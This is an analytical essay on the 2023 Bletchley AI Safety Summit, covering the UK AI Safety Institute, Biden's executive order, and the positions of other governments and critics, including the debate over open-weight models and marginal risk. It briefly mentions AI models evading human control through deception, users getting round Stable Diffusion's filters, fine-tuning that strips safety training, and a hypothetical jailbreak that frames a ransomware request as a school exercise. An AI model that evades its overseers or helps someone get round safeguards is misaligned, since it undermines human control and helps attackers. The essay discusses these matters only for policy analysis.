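The AI Safety Institute's founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed four priorities for early evaluations: dual-use capabilities, effects on society, the security of systems and their safeguards, and loss of control. Dual-use capabilities included cyber-crime, biological and chemical science, persuasion, large disinformation campaigns and the acquisition of weapons. The paper repeated Sunak's national security argument for having a public body run the evaluations, and added that outsiders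 could not verify companies' tests of their own systems.

By February 2024 the AI Safety Institute had narrowed its misuse work to two workstreams, one on chemical and biological capabilities and one on offensive cyber capabilities. These matched the two fields named in the Declaration, except that the institute restored chemistry, which the governments had left out. Persuasion had moved to the work on autonomous systems, and disinformation no longer appeared by name under misuse.

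The Declaration probably did not set the institute's agenda by itself. The institute traced that agenda to the UK's discussion paper, talks with industry and academia, and the statement of 2 November. It said it had chosen areas where the risks were significant and plausible, and where it had expertise or could find partners with it. The Taskforce had been working with cyber and biosecurity specialists since before the summit, so the choice partly reflects who had already been recruited.

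The institute had 23 technical researchers in February and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year, according to Hogarth. It could not test every model, so it chose those that seemed most likely to have harmful abilities, judging partly by the computing power used in training and by how widely they would be available. It planned to examine both openly released and restricted models.

The institute kept the details of its methods confidential so that developers could not tailor their models to the tests. This was reasonable, but it meant that outsiders could not fully verify the tests, and the government had criticised companies for running tests that nobody else could verify. The institute promised to publish some results, and in May 2024 it released its first set, covering cyber, chemical and biological abilities, safeguards and autonomous systems, as the AI Security Institute's *Fourth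 progress report* records. Those tests used models that were already public.

Companies kept the final decision on whether to release their models. In its founding paper for the institute, the UK government stated that the institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions. The institute later called itself "a secondary check". A company could still release a model after the institute told it that the model gave real help to hackers.

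Companies could also decline the test. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic did not submit its latest model to the institute in September 2026. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* quoted a government spokesperson, who replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only a week earlier. On 25 September, however, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. Both companies had attended the meeting on 2 November 2023, but neither had promised to submit every model.

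## Where governments disagreed with the UK's emphasis

The UK built its testing programme around hacking and weapons. No other government seems to have publicly rejected cyber-attacks or biological misuse as subjects for the Bletchley summit, but governments disagreed about which other harms deserved equal attention, whether to rely on law or on voluntary testing, and who should have access to the technology. Most of the evidence comes from speeches and official texts meant for the public, which reveal little about what negotiators requested in private.

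### The United States

On 1 November, while delegates were meeting at Bletchley, US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the US Embassy in London. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she began her account of AI's dangers with the UK's two areas of emphasis, cybersecurity and biotechnology. She warned of AI-enabled cyber-attacks on an unprecedented scale and of "AI-formulated bio-weapons" that could endanger millions of lives, and noted that people often called these threats existential.

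She then asked whether some everyday harms were also existential for the people who suffered them. Her examples included an elderly man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, and a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She also described a democracy in which people can no longer tell fact from fiction. She argued that AI safety had to cover the "full spectrum" of risk.

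Some of Harris's examples are misuse, since the abusive partner and many people who spread disinformation use AI deliberately to cause harm. She was therefore widening the idea of misuse to include ordinary victims, as well as adding harm from error and bias. She also suggested that cyber-attacks could threaten humanity's existence, which the UK's October papers had not. Her list does not include loss of control, the UK's other main category.

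The Washington Post's *Global Adversaries and Allies Reach First Agreement on Containing AI Risks* (2023) described the speech as "counter-programming". Asked about the difference in focus, Matt Clifford said the summit was about "next year's models", not long-term risk. This was a fair answer to anyone who thought the UK was preoccupied with the distant future, but it did not really answer Harris, whose examples came from systems people were already using.

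Some ministers at Bletchley shared her view. Alexandra Reeve Givens, the head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, told The Washington Post that officials in one closed session had focused on current harms, such as automated systems in criminal justice. Givens got the impression that ministers accepted that frontier risks were important but wanted to deal with present ones too. The UK government's summary of the fourth roundtable, on AI in society, also described threats to democracy, human rights and equality as "existential".

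President Joe Biden had signed a much more precise text, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), two days before Harris's speech. Most of its eight guiding principles concern matters such as workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy, so the order as a whole was at least as broad as the speech. But Biden applied its reporting duties only to developers of the most powerful models and owners of very large computing clusters, and the concerns behind those duties were close to the UK's.

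The duties on developers depended on a new category, the "dual-use foundation model". Such a model had to meet four conditions:

- Its developer had trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means learning from data that people have not labelled.
- It had at least tens of billions of parameters.
- People could apply it in a wide range of contexts.
- It performed very well at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

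Biden's first example of such a task was making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other two were enabling powerful cyber-attacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets, and evading human control through deception or concealment.

These examples are far more specific than anything in the Declaration. The American definition concerned only capabilities, so a model still counted as dual-use even if its developer had added safeguards. The wording about easy modification is especially relevant to open-weight models.

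Terms such as "substantially" and "powerful" would have been difficult to apply to an untested model, so Biden set provisional thresholds based on the computation used in training, to apply until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. The general threshold was 10²⁶ operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses or the make-up of proteins, it was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Owners also had to report computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the general threshold in about 11.5 days and the biological one in about 17 minutes.

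The lower threshold covered biological design tools, which need much less computation than a large chatbot. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, a commentary from a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that people could use these tools to design new pathogens or toxins, or to alter a genetic sequence just enough to evade screening of DNA orders. The threshold also seems to have covered models that did not fit the order's own definition. For example, a developer would have had to report a program trained only on protein sequences, even though it had not learned from broad data and might be useless outside biology.

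CSIS observed that Biden's long order was specific about only a few issues, including biosecurity. In a second CSIS commentary, *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, Michael Frank suggested that exempting models below a certain size reflected an industry belief that smaller models are inherently safer. If so, the biological threshold was a sensible exception, because a small specialised model can be dangerous in its own field.

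Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected a model's parameters from theft, and the results of red teaming. Until official testing guidance was ready, they had to include any results on four subjects: help for non-state actors seeking biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Bias was not on this interim list, so although the order covered the full spectrum that Harris described, this duty did not. The interim rule applied only to tests that companies had chosen to run, and it did not require models to pass them.

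Biden did not share the UK's focus on non-state hackers. He instructed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report when a foreign customer, whether a criminal or a government, trained a large model that could assist malicious cyber activity.

The United States accepted the UK's two fields, defined them more precisely and added other harms. The definition and thresholds lasted less than 15 months. President Donald Trump rescinded the order that contained them on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

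### The European Union

The European Commission is the only participant apart from the UK whose requests during the drafting became public in any detail. Milligan and Deutsch reported in October 2023 that it wanted a process for international collaboration on frontier safety. It also wanted any agreement to fit the EU's AI legislation, with a focus on misuse in cyber-attacks and on advanced systems escaping control. The Commission therefore explicitly supported the UK's focus on cybersecurity. The reported request does not mention biology, but a single sentence in a news article is too little to show that the Commission was less worried about it.

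The European Commission differed with the UK mainly over law. On 2 November, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, called for "binding principled rules" and for public authorities that could intervene when companies' self-regulation failed (*Remarks of President von der Leyen at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit*, 2023). She compared such rules to motorway guardrails, which keep traffic on the road without stopping it. A week earlier, Sunak had argued that governments should understand the technology before writing laws about it.

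The EU's AI Act was then in the last stages of negotiation. Von der Leyen said it would support innovation and limit regulation to high risks. She also described a possible European AI Office that would oversee the most advanced models, contribute to testing standards and enforce common rules in all 27 member states. The British institute had no enforcement powers.

She proposed four elements of a wider international system:

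- independent scientists with the money and computing power to evaluate models
- internationally accepted standards for safety testing
- a standard procedure for reporting and following up every significant incident caused by "errors or misuse"
- international alerts, based on warnings from trusted organisations

The first two were close to what the UK was already doing, while the other two address a weakness in pre-release testing. As she pointed out, nobody can test a complex algorithm exhaustively, so developers must also act quickly when something goes wrong. Suppose criminals find that a chatbot will write working ransomware if they phrase the request as a school exercise. Such testing could easily miss this, but a prompt report would let other developers check their models for the same flaw.

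Her model for this was aviation, where airlines and regulators investigate errors and publish what they learn. The comparison suits accidents better than misuse, because publishing a mechanical fault helps other airlines and endangers nobody, while publishing a jailbreak also helps attackers. Her other example, sharing security alerts about cyber-attacks, is closer to the problem because people in cybersecurity already have to decide how much to disclose and when.

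Von der Leyen mentioned misuse only in passing and did not mention biological weapons. She disagreed with the UK about what governments should do next, but did not dispute its choice of risks. The EU endorsed both the Declaration and the statement on testing.

### France and the dispute over open-weight models

France had an economic reason to be cautious about treating open-weight models mainly as a danger. Its best-known AI company, Mistral AI, had raised $113 million in its first month and hoped to stand out from larger rivals partly by releasing its models openly. According to CSIS, open-source AI was a core element of the French national AI strategy. This evidence comes from industrial policy, so it does not show what French ministers argued at Bletchley.

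The British and American governments were moderately concerned about open release. In October, UK officials had described both its dangers and its benefits, and had not called for a ban. Biden's order did not ban it either, but it counted a model as dual-use if someone could easily modify it to become dangerous, and it required developers to report who held the parameters of such models.

Delegates discussed the question in the second roundtable, on unpredictable advances in AI. The summary, which the UK government published as chair, credits open access with providing transparency and making research possible. But nobody can withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it, even if someone later discovers a dangerous capability. The summary therefore expresses "particular concern" about misuse and calls for an open discussion of the risks and benefits. It also recommends rigorous testing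 of new frontier models in secure conditions, and warns against skipping or rushing tests because of a model's promised benefits.

The argument about withdrawal is strong, but whether a particular model is too dangerous to release depends on how much it would help someone do harm. Neither a model that writes mediocre phishing emails nor one that can guide a novice through making a weapon can be recalled once released, but a government would have much less reason to prevent the release of the first.

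Tino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, chaired another of the roundtables. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023), he wrote that most of the AI safety community saw serious risks in completely open models, while "a few puritans" defended them on principle. The word "puritans" suggests that he found the majority more convincing. He also gave the best economic argument for open models, that they might keep power from gathering in a handful of companies. He did not say which governments held which view.

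CSIS noted that delegates were generally sceptical of open models, and thought this scepticism was aimed almost entirely at Meta's Llama 2. According to the UK government's summary, the scientists' roundtable, chaired by the UK's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, said that people needed to discuss open and closed release "but not too heatedly", and that the size of the model mattered.

Support for open models did not prevent cooperation on testing. France, Meta and Mistral AI all endorsed the statement of 2 November.

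### China

China supported action against misuse and also asked for wider access to AI. Its fullest statement was the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which the ministry's website dates to 20 October, four days after the date on the leaked draft. The initiative called on countries to work together against the malicious use of AI by "terrorists, extreme forces, and transnational organized criminal groups". This is closer to the UK's interest in non-state actors than anything in the Declaration.

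The initiative does not mention biological weapons or cyber-attacks. China's concerns in it extend beyond criminals and terrorists to how governments might use AI. It opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation and interfere in other countries' affairs, and it calls on major countries in particular to be careful with military AI.

Several of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' other requests would have been familiar to British officials. The ministry wanted AI to remain under human control and proposed a risk-based testing system. It also called for personal data to be protected and opposed discrimination in the design and use of AI, a subject the UK had left to other forums.

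The larger disagreement was over access. In the initiative, the Chinese government said that every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, has an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' progress and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt AI supply chains. The last phrase probably refers to American restrictions on exporting advanced computer chips, although the text does not name the United States.

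Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, repeated much of this at the summit's opening session. In a Reuters report, Coulter, Sandle and James quoted an official translation in which Wu said all countries have equal rights and called for AI technologies to be publicly available "on open source terms". ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* also quotes him asking for developing countries to have a stronger voice in AI governance. Some of these sentences follow the October initiative almost word for word, so the speech is better read as a statement of existing policy than as a reply to anything the UK proposed that week.

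China's request for open access partly conflicts with its concern about misuse. If a company publishes a capable model under open-source terms, terrorists and criminal groups can download it. The initiative's demand for AI that people can review, monitor and trace is also hard to meet once copies are running on private computers. The two aims are compatible if developers release only models that give little help to attackers, but the Chinese government did not suggest who would decide which models those are.

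On the same day that Wu called for open access, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the roundtable where participants expressed particular concern about open models. This shows that Chinese views on the subject could be more varied than the official speech suggested. It is not evidence of a split within the Chinese government, because Zeng was reporting a discussion among many people as its chair and was not there as China's negotiator.

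China also preferred a different forum. It supported discussions within the UN on a new international institution to govern AI. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, similarly called at Bletchley for an AI organisation under the UN, according to CSIS. South Korea is an American ally, so support for a UN body was not simply a sign of opposition to the West.

### India, Brazil and the African signatories

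India agreed to discuss misuse but asked for more attention to everyday users of technology. Its technology minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, was due to take part in the misuse roundtable, which focused on biosecurity and cybersecurity. But his plenary speech, as reported in ANI's *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023), was mainly about "user harm" and the accountability of online platforms. He said governments had let innovation get ahead of regulation for 10 or 15 years, which led to toxicity and misinformation on social media, and he did not want them to repeat this with AI.

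Chandrasekhar's argument does not fit well with the idea that developing countries wanted access while rich ones wanted safety. He was closer to von der Leyen than to Sunak on the timing of regulation. He also wanted a coalition of nations, rather than just one or two, to shape the rules for technology. According to IndiaAI (2023), a government website, he spoke on the second day about using AI to improve public services. He and the British AI minister, Viscount Camrose, agreed to work together on user harm, which shows that the UK was willing to discuss the subject outside the summit's main agenda.

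Brazil's position is harder to establish. Brazil and China both took part in the UN Security Council's July 2023 debate on AI, held under the British presidency (*9381st meeting*, 2023). Digital Watch's *UNSC meeting* reports that Brazil and Ghana favoured a "whole-of-society" approach that would draw on private companies while keeping human rights at its centre. This aim is broader than preventing misuse, but it is not a criticism of the summit, which was still more than three months away.

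A clearer Brazilian statement dates from 2026. ANBA's *Brazil's Lula calls for UN-led AI governance* quotes President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva arguing at that year's summit in New Delhi that no other forum could replace the universality of the UN. He wanted governance to be "multilateral, inclusive, and development-oriented". His remarks may reflect a long-standing Brazilian preference, but they are not evidence of what Brazil's delegates said at Bletchley.

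The African ministers spoke mostly about opportunity. Nigeria's Bosun Tijani called AI a historic chance to give people everywhere access to knowledge for development, according to We Are Tech Africa's *Nigeria, Kenya, and Rwanda sign global declaration on AI risks and opportunities*. He also asked for safe, ethical and inclusive development. Kenya's digital economy minister, Eliud Owallo, hoped that cooperation would ensure that developing countries were "not left behind". *Combining forces*, from the Canadian development agency IDRC, quotes him on a partnership that seems to be a funding programme for AI in Africa, so his remark is weak evidence of his view of the Declaration.

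The most concrete response to such concerns at the summit was an £80 million collaboration, beginning in Africa, to support local expertise and computing power. The UK government's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023) announced the programme, to which the UK would contribute £38 million. This would help African researchers build and adapt AI for their own needs, but it gave their governments no right to use or inspect the frontier models that the summit was about.

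Cuéllar confirmed that some delegates wanted more attention to technology transfer and to the public benefits of AI in developing countries. He wrote that few people denied the importance of these subjects, but that there was much argument about how to address them. His account is less reliable on the formal outcome, because it wrongly includes Brazil, China and India in the testing agreement.

### The passages that answered these concerns

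The Declaration has language for most of these positions, though it usually promises less than the government concerned had asked for.

| Request | Governments on record | Corresponding passage | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to everyday harms | United States, India | Fairness, bias, privacy and accountability are among the issues called "critically important" | Specific measures |
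| Binding rules | EU | Countries may classify risks according to their own circumstances and laws | A commitment to legislate |
| Help for developing countries | China, Kenya | Governments "welcome" policies that could strengthen AI capacity | Money, computing power and technology transfer |
| A UN institution | China, South Korea | Cooperation through "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives" | Any new body |
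| Open access to AI | China; France through its industrial policy | None | Any position on open release |

The governments affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing" everyday harms such as bias. For frontier risks such as biological misuse, they called only better understanding especially urgent. However, the agenda at the end of the Declaration concerns frontier risks and provides little follow-up on everyday harms.

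The paragraph on development is more cautious. In it, the governments noted the importance of "bridging the digital divide" and welcomed policies that could help developing countries build their AI abilities, but they did not commit to adopting any. The UK government's summaries of two other roundtables are somewhat firmer. One calls for action on the digital divide through education and skills, and the other lists sharing the benefits of AI as one of three international priorities for the following year.

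The government that a passage suits best did not necessarily write it. For example, Harris gave her speech after the wording was final, so the paragraph on everyday harms cannot have been a response to the speech, although American negotiators may have made the same argument earlier.

The passage on classifying risks is hard to trace to one government. It suits the EU, whose AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk, and the Commission had asked for an agreement that fitted European law. But China had also asked for AI to be managed according to risk level, and the UK wanted room for its own lighter approach. The same sentence calls for respect for "applicable legal frameworks", which any of the 28 countries could have wanted.

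China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and the African signatories all had reasons to want the development paragraph. The UK had a reason to offer it, because a broad group of signatories was one of the summit's main achievements. The published extracts from the leaked draft don't show whether the paragraph was in the text from the start.

The Declaration does not mention open-weight models, and this is the hardest omission to explain. France and China had reasons to resist a warning about them, though many of the delegates who discussed the subject at Bletchley would have welcomed one. But the British government had not decided its own position and may never have proposed a warning.

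## Critics outside government and the replies to them

Charities, trade unions, software companies and academics criticised the summit, sometimes for opposite reasons. Many thought the UK worried too much about remote catastrophes, while others thought the governments had said too little about them. Some critics belonged to more than one camp. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, who chaired one of the roundtables at Bletchley, signed a statement there against a narrow focus on frontier models and also signed Mozilla's defence of open AI.

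### Present harms and the people who suffer them

Two months before the summit, Davies and Birtwistle (2023) wrote *Seizing the ‘AI moment’* for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society. They divided AI harms into four kinds: accidents, such as a hiring tool that discriminates; misuse; harms from the way companies build AI, such as poor working conditions; and structural harms, such as a few companies gaining too much economic power. They thought a global safety regime could reasonably cover all four.

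Davies and Birtwistle objected in particular to using "frontier" as a boundary. Risk depends on where people use a system as well as on what it can do, so a model well behind the frontier can still cause unexpected harm when someone uses it in a new setting without testing it there. If governments defined safety mainly by extreme risks, they would in practice exclude every existing system from the international discussion. Davies and Birtwistle also asked whose safety was at stake. Deepfake pornography, for example, harms mostly women, and bad working conditions in the AI supply chain mostly affect poor workers in the Global South. The UK government acknowledged before the summit that AI safety had no universally agreed definition, so the narrow definition was a choice of priorities.

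On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals made a similar complaint in an open letter to Rishi Sunak. The organisers were the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI. The signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla and union federations with tens of millions of members. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes much of the letter. The signatories described people who lose their jobs because of an algorithm or whose postcode counts against them in a loan application. They also mentioned biometric surveillance, discredited predictive policing, and small businesses and artists squeezed out by large technology companies.

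The letter's signatories objected to both the agenda and the guest list. They accused the organisers of "speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier systems. That description fits the sessions on loss of control better than the work on cybersecurity, since criminals were already using AI for scams. The quoted passages do not mention hacking or biological weapons, so they do not directly challenge the UK's choice of cybersecurity and biotechnology.

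Some critics made a more specific complaint about who was invited. Kate Bell of the TUC said the organisers had denied unions and wider civil society proper representation, although AI already affected who got hired and fired. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group pointed out that British public bodies were themselves using automated decisions that exposed people to error and bias. Amnesty International's *Sunak's AI Summit should consider possible discriminatory impact of the technology* gives the example of Sunak promoting AI tools a week earlier as a way to "clamp down" on benefit fraud. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reports concerns about the people who label training data and about the absence of the unions whose members would have to work with AI.

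On the first day, 12 organisations and experts at the summit, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and Schaake, issued a joint statement, *Post-Summit civil society communique* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023). They asked governments to enforce existing laws first, then to add independent testing, ways for people who are harmed to obtain redress, legal liability and penalties. Without dismissing future risks, they argued that a country that lacked the laws and institutions to deal with current problems would be badly prepared for later ones. They also wanted evaluators to study systems where people use them as well as in a laboratory.

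On the second day of the summit, Amba Kak, who runs the American research institute AI Now, told government leaders and company executives that she was one of "woefully few civil society voices" in the room. She also asked what would happen to products already on the market with known effects on jobs and privacy, and endorsed Vice President Harris's argument that such harms can be existential for the victims (Kak 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*).

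The UK government's summary of the fourth roundtable, which Schaake chaired, records much of this. Participants wanted clarity about how existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property applied to AI, and evaluations that measured effects on society and continued after a model's release. They also wanted a wide range of citizens, including young people, to have a role, for instance on government advisory boards.

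The UK's main answer was that other forums would deal with bias, misinformation and lost jobs. The government could have made a stronger argument than the one it published. Parliament could restrict predictive policing, or give a dismissed worker the right to have a person review the decision, without asking anyone abroad. It could do much less about a model that an American company builds and a criminal in a third country uses against a British hospital. With only two days of ministers' time, there was a good case for using it on problems that no country could handle alone. But the same reasoning would have put the market power of large AI companies on the agenda, because most of them are foreign too.

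The second answer is that, in the Declaration's third paragraph, the governments called for urgent attention to everyday harms such as bias. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher at Cambridge, welcomed this paragraph and warned in his *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023) that attention to frontier AI must not detract from work on these harms, many of which affect vulnerable communities. The paragraph disproves the charge that the governments ignored present harms, though they planned little follow-up.

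The boundary between the two groups of risks was also less clear than the division of labour implied. The *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, the UK government's October survey of the evidence, said that discrimination by a biased model "can be seen as a kind of alignment problem", because the system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The Declaration's wording on alignment could therefore cover a frontier model that unfairly rejects job applicants, though few readers would think of that example.

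The government's reply to criticism of the guest list was weaker. In a written statement after the summit, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023), ministers said they had gathered views from hundreds of British stakeholders beforehand. This consultation had some value, but it did not allow a union to respond directly to a chief executive at the summit. CSIS reported that most of the civil society groups in London for the summit met separately at the British Library because they were not on the guest list. The wish for a small meeting explains the limited number of seats, but not why companies received so many of them.

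### Large companies and open-weight models

Other critics asked who would profit from the UK's choice of risks. *Bletchley Park AI Summit* (2023), an article from the French think tank IRIS, used the phrase "smart lobbying" in its subtitle. The most prominent accuser was Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. On the weekend before the summit, he wrote that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "doing massive corporate lobbying", according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*.

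LeCun argued that if governments became frightened enough, they would adopt rules that only closed models could satisfy, and open-weight models would be "regulated out of existence". A few companies on the American West Coast and in China would then control AI, which he considered the real catastrophe. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports that he called this "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. He also found it "incredibly arrogant" of his rivals to think that only they could develop AI safely. Meta published its own models, so it stood to gain from light rules, while its competitors might gain from strict ones.

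On 31 October Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, released a more moderate defence of openness, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. It eventually attracted more than 1,800 signatures. Besides LeCun, the signatories included the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, Mistral AI's head Arthur Mensch, and France's digital minister Jean-Noël Barrot, whose government had industrial reasons to favour open models.

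The signatories accepted that malicious people could abuse open models, but argued that people had abused proprietary technology too, and that public access and scrutiny usually made technology safer. They said openness would let independent researchers study the risks, help regulators monitor large systems and make it easier for new companies to compete. They called the belief that tight proprietary control was the only protection "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They disagreed among themselves about how developers should release models, so the statement does not defend the release of every model. It mentions neither biological weapons nor cyber-attacks.

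Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023) applied the argument to the summit a week later. It criticises the reliance on self-regulation and says there were "nods" towards licensing large language models, which could concentrate power further. It also warns that some people were using fear of existential risk to propose measures that would shut down open-source AI.

The governments at Bletchley adopted no such measure, so the threat to open models lay in what they might do later.

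There is better evidence for corporate influence. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, strongly supported the focus on misuse and loss of control. But Caetano and Simpson-Young (2023), in *Gradient Institute policy recommendations for the AI Safety Summit*, wrote that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were known to have influenced the summit. They considered some influence desirable because the companies knew their own models best, but warned that the companies could strengthen their market position and avoid liability for harm. They proposed including advocates of open-source AI in any follow-up group. Kak also raised the problem of competition in her speech, arguing that the push for ever larger models increased demand for chips, cloud computing and data that only a few companies controlled, and that regulators had already let one such concentration of market power develop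 by acting too late.

Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* objected at the time that not every safety rule amounts to regulatory capture, and noted that even challengers to the largest companies were asking for government intervention. Hassabis denied the charge and said three groups of risks needed to be dealt with: near-term harms such as bias and deepfakes, misuse, and the longer-term problem of controlling AI. He described misuse as a question of "proliferation" and of who has access.

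The best argument against open release concerns proliferation. Nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, as delegates pointed out in the second roundtable. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, accept this point even though they see large benefits in openness. They recount that Meta gave researchers its first LLaMA model in March 2023 under a non-commercial licence and someone soon leaked the parameters. After the open release of the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, users easily got round its filters, and pornographic images, some resembling real people, spread quickly.

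Mozilla's comparison with proprietary technology is incomplete, because the owner of a closed model can still act against abuse. But Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed release is safe, because safeguards on company servers fail and users can sometimes remove a model's safety training through the company's own fine-tuning service. Developers can also choose an option between open and closed release. In 2019, OpenAI released four versions of GPT-2 over about nine months, from the smallest to the largest, and found no evidence of misuse during that period.

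The dispute continued into 2026, after newer models had replaced those that started it. Belshaw (2026), in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, published a transcript of LeCun's speech at that year's UN Open Source Week and summarised it as a warning that exaggerated fears could lead to rules that destroy open alternatives. Hassabis told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that within 18 months open-source models could contain serious cyber capabilities and "far graver" biological and nuclear threats, beyond any government's control. He proposed an industry-funded watchdog that would screen the most advanced models and answer to the US government. The industry funding is unlikely to reassure people worried about regulatory capture.

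### The missing baseline

In February 2024 Kapoor and 24 colleagues proposed a method for judging how much a model adds to existing dangers. Some of the group worked for organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. One member, Arvind Narayanan, had also commented on the UK's discussion paper. The group wrote about open models in general, not about Bletchley, but its method applies equally well to British officials' claims.

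They defined marginal risk as the extra risk that a model creates compared with existing technology, closed models or another suitable reference point. An analyst would establish it in six steps:

1. Identify the threat: who might attack, with what resources, and how.
2. Describe how large the risk already is without the model.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters, and the laws against the harm.
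4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could improve the defences in response, including with AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Marginal risk is a broader measure than uplift because it includes what happens after a model has helped someone. Suppose a model lets a fraudster write 10,000 scam emails a day instead of 1,000, but the email provider blocks the account after 100. The fraudster can write ten times as many emails, yet no more of them reach the public. If the fraudster could open new accounts freely, the same model would do much more damage.

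Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. The biosecurity study, which shared two authors with the MIT classroom exercise, did not address four steps: the existing risk, evidence of added risk, the ease of new defences, and its own assumptions. The cybersecurity study did not address three. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that an incomplete study is not enough by itself to establish that open models have made society less safe, though it is not necessarily flawed.

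Applied to the UK's discussion paper, the six steps give a mixed result.

| Step | Biology and chemistry | Cyber-attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Weapons development by unspecified malicious users | Phishing, malicious software and intrusion, by unskilled and skilled attackers |
| Existing risk | Weak points in supply chains; no account of past attacks | Infrastructure already a frequent target; most attackers rely on deception |
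| Existing defences | Barriers to laboratory work, without much detail | Brief mentions of antivirus software and human defenders |
| Added risk | Unclear, because studies lacked a comparison with web search | "Limited" uplift, though skilled attackers save time |
| New defences | Little beyond the difficulty of safeguarding open design tools | Detecting unusual activity and scanning for flaws, possibly with a delay |
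| Uncertainty | Notes that experts disagree | Calls the balance of attack and defence uncertain |

The section on cyber-attacks covers most of the steps at least briefly, while the section on biology has large gaps. For example, officials wrote that a model may explain how to acquire biological materials. The importance of this depends on whether a search engine gives the same explanation and whether the supplier would check the customer before sending anything. A model might save a would-be attacker some reading but still make no difference if the supplier refuses the order.

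Officials admitted the gap, but some supporters of the summit were less careful. Caetano and Simpson-Young described existing frontier models as "proven to be capable of helping non-experts cause a pandemic". One of their examples of demonstrated danger was an early version of GPT-4 that explained how to build a bomb or make dangerous chemicals. This was good evidence that the early version needed safeguards, but it did not show how much more someone could do with the model than with a library.

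This objection applies less to the Declaration, which makes no claim about what AI had already done. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) later extended the objection, recommending that researchers use clear controls and study every step from obtaining materials and skills to deploying a harmful substance, instead of testing only what a model knows.

One good reply is that a missing baseline leaves the risk unknown, and possibly large. Sandbrink (2023) had argued in June that GPT-4 could already supply information that might have enabled past biological weapons efforts to succeed. The comparison is with what earlier groups knew, not with what anyone can now find online, but it does suggest that a lack of information has sometimes been a real obstacle.

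The size of the possible harm matters too. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. That adds an expected 100 deaths a year, but an experiment with a few dozen volunteers could not detect so small a change. A government that waited for clear evidence of increased risk might not act until after an attack.

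A third difficulty is choosing the baseline. If testers compare each model only with the previous one, every step may look harmless. Ten successive models that each raise a novice's success rate by three percentage points would together raise it by 30 points. Kapoor and colleagues allow for different reference points, so their method can measure the total increase, but only if analysts keep one fixed baseline, such as the internet before chatbots.

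Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged other limits to their method. It gives no way to weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the risks, and it cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of. They asked governments to fund research independent of developers, and thought further measures might follow if that research found significant risks. The UK was setting up its institute to do something close to this. The objection is therefore a better argument against confident speeches than against testing. Two studies had already compared language models with the internet by the time Kapoor and colleagues published their paper.

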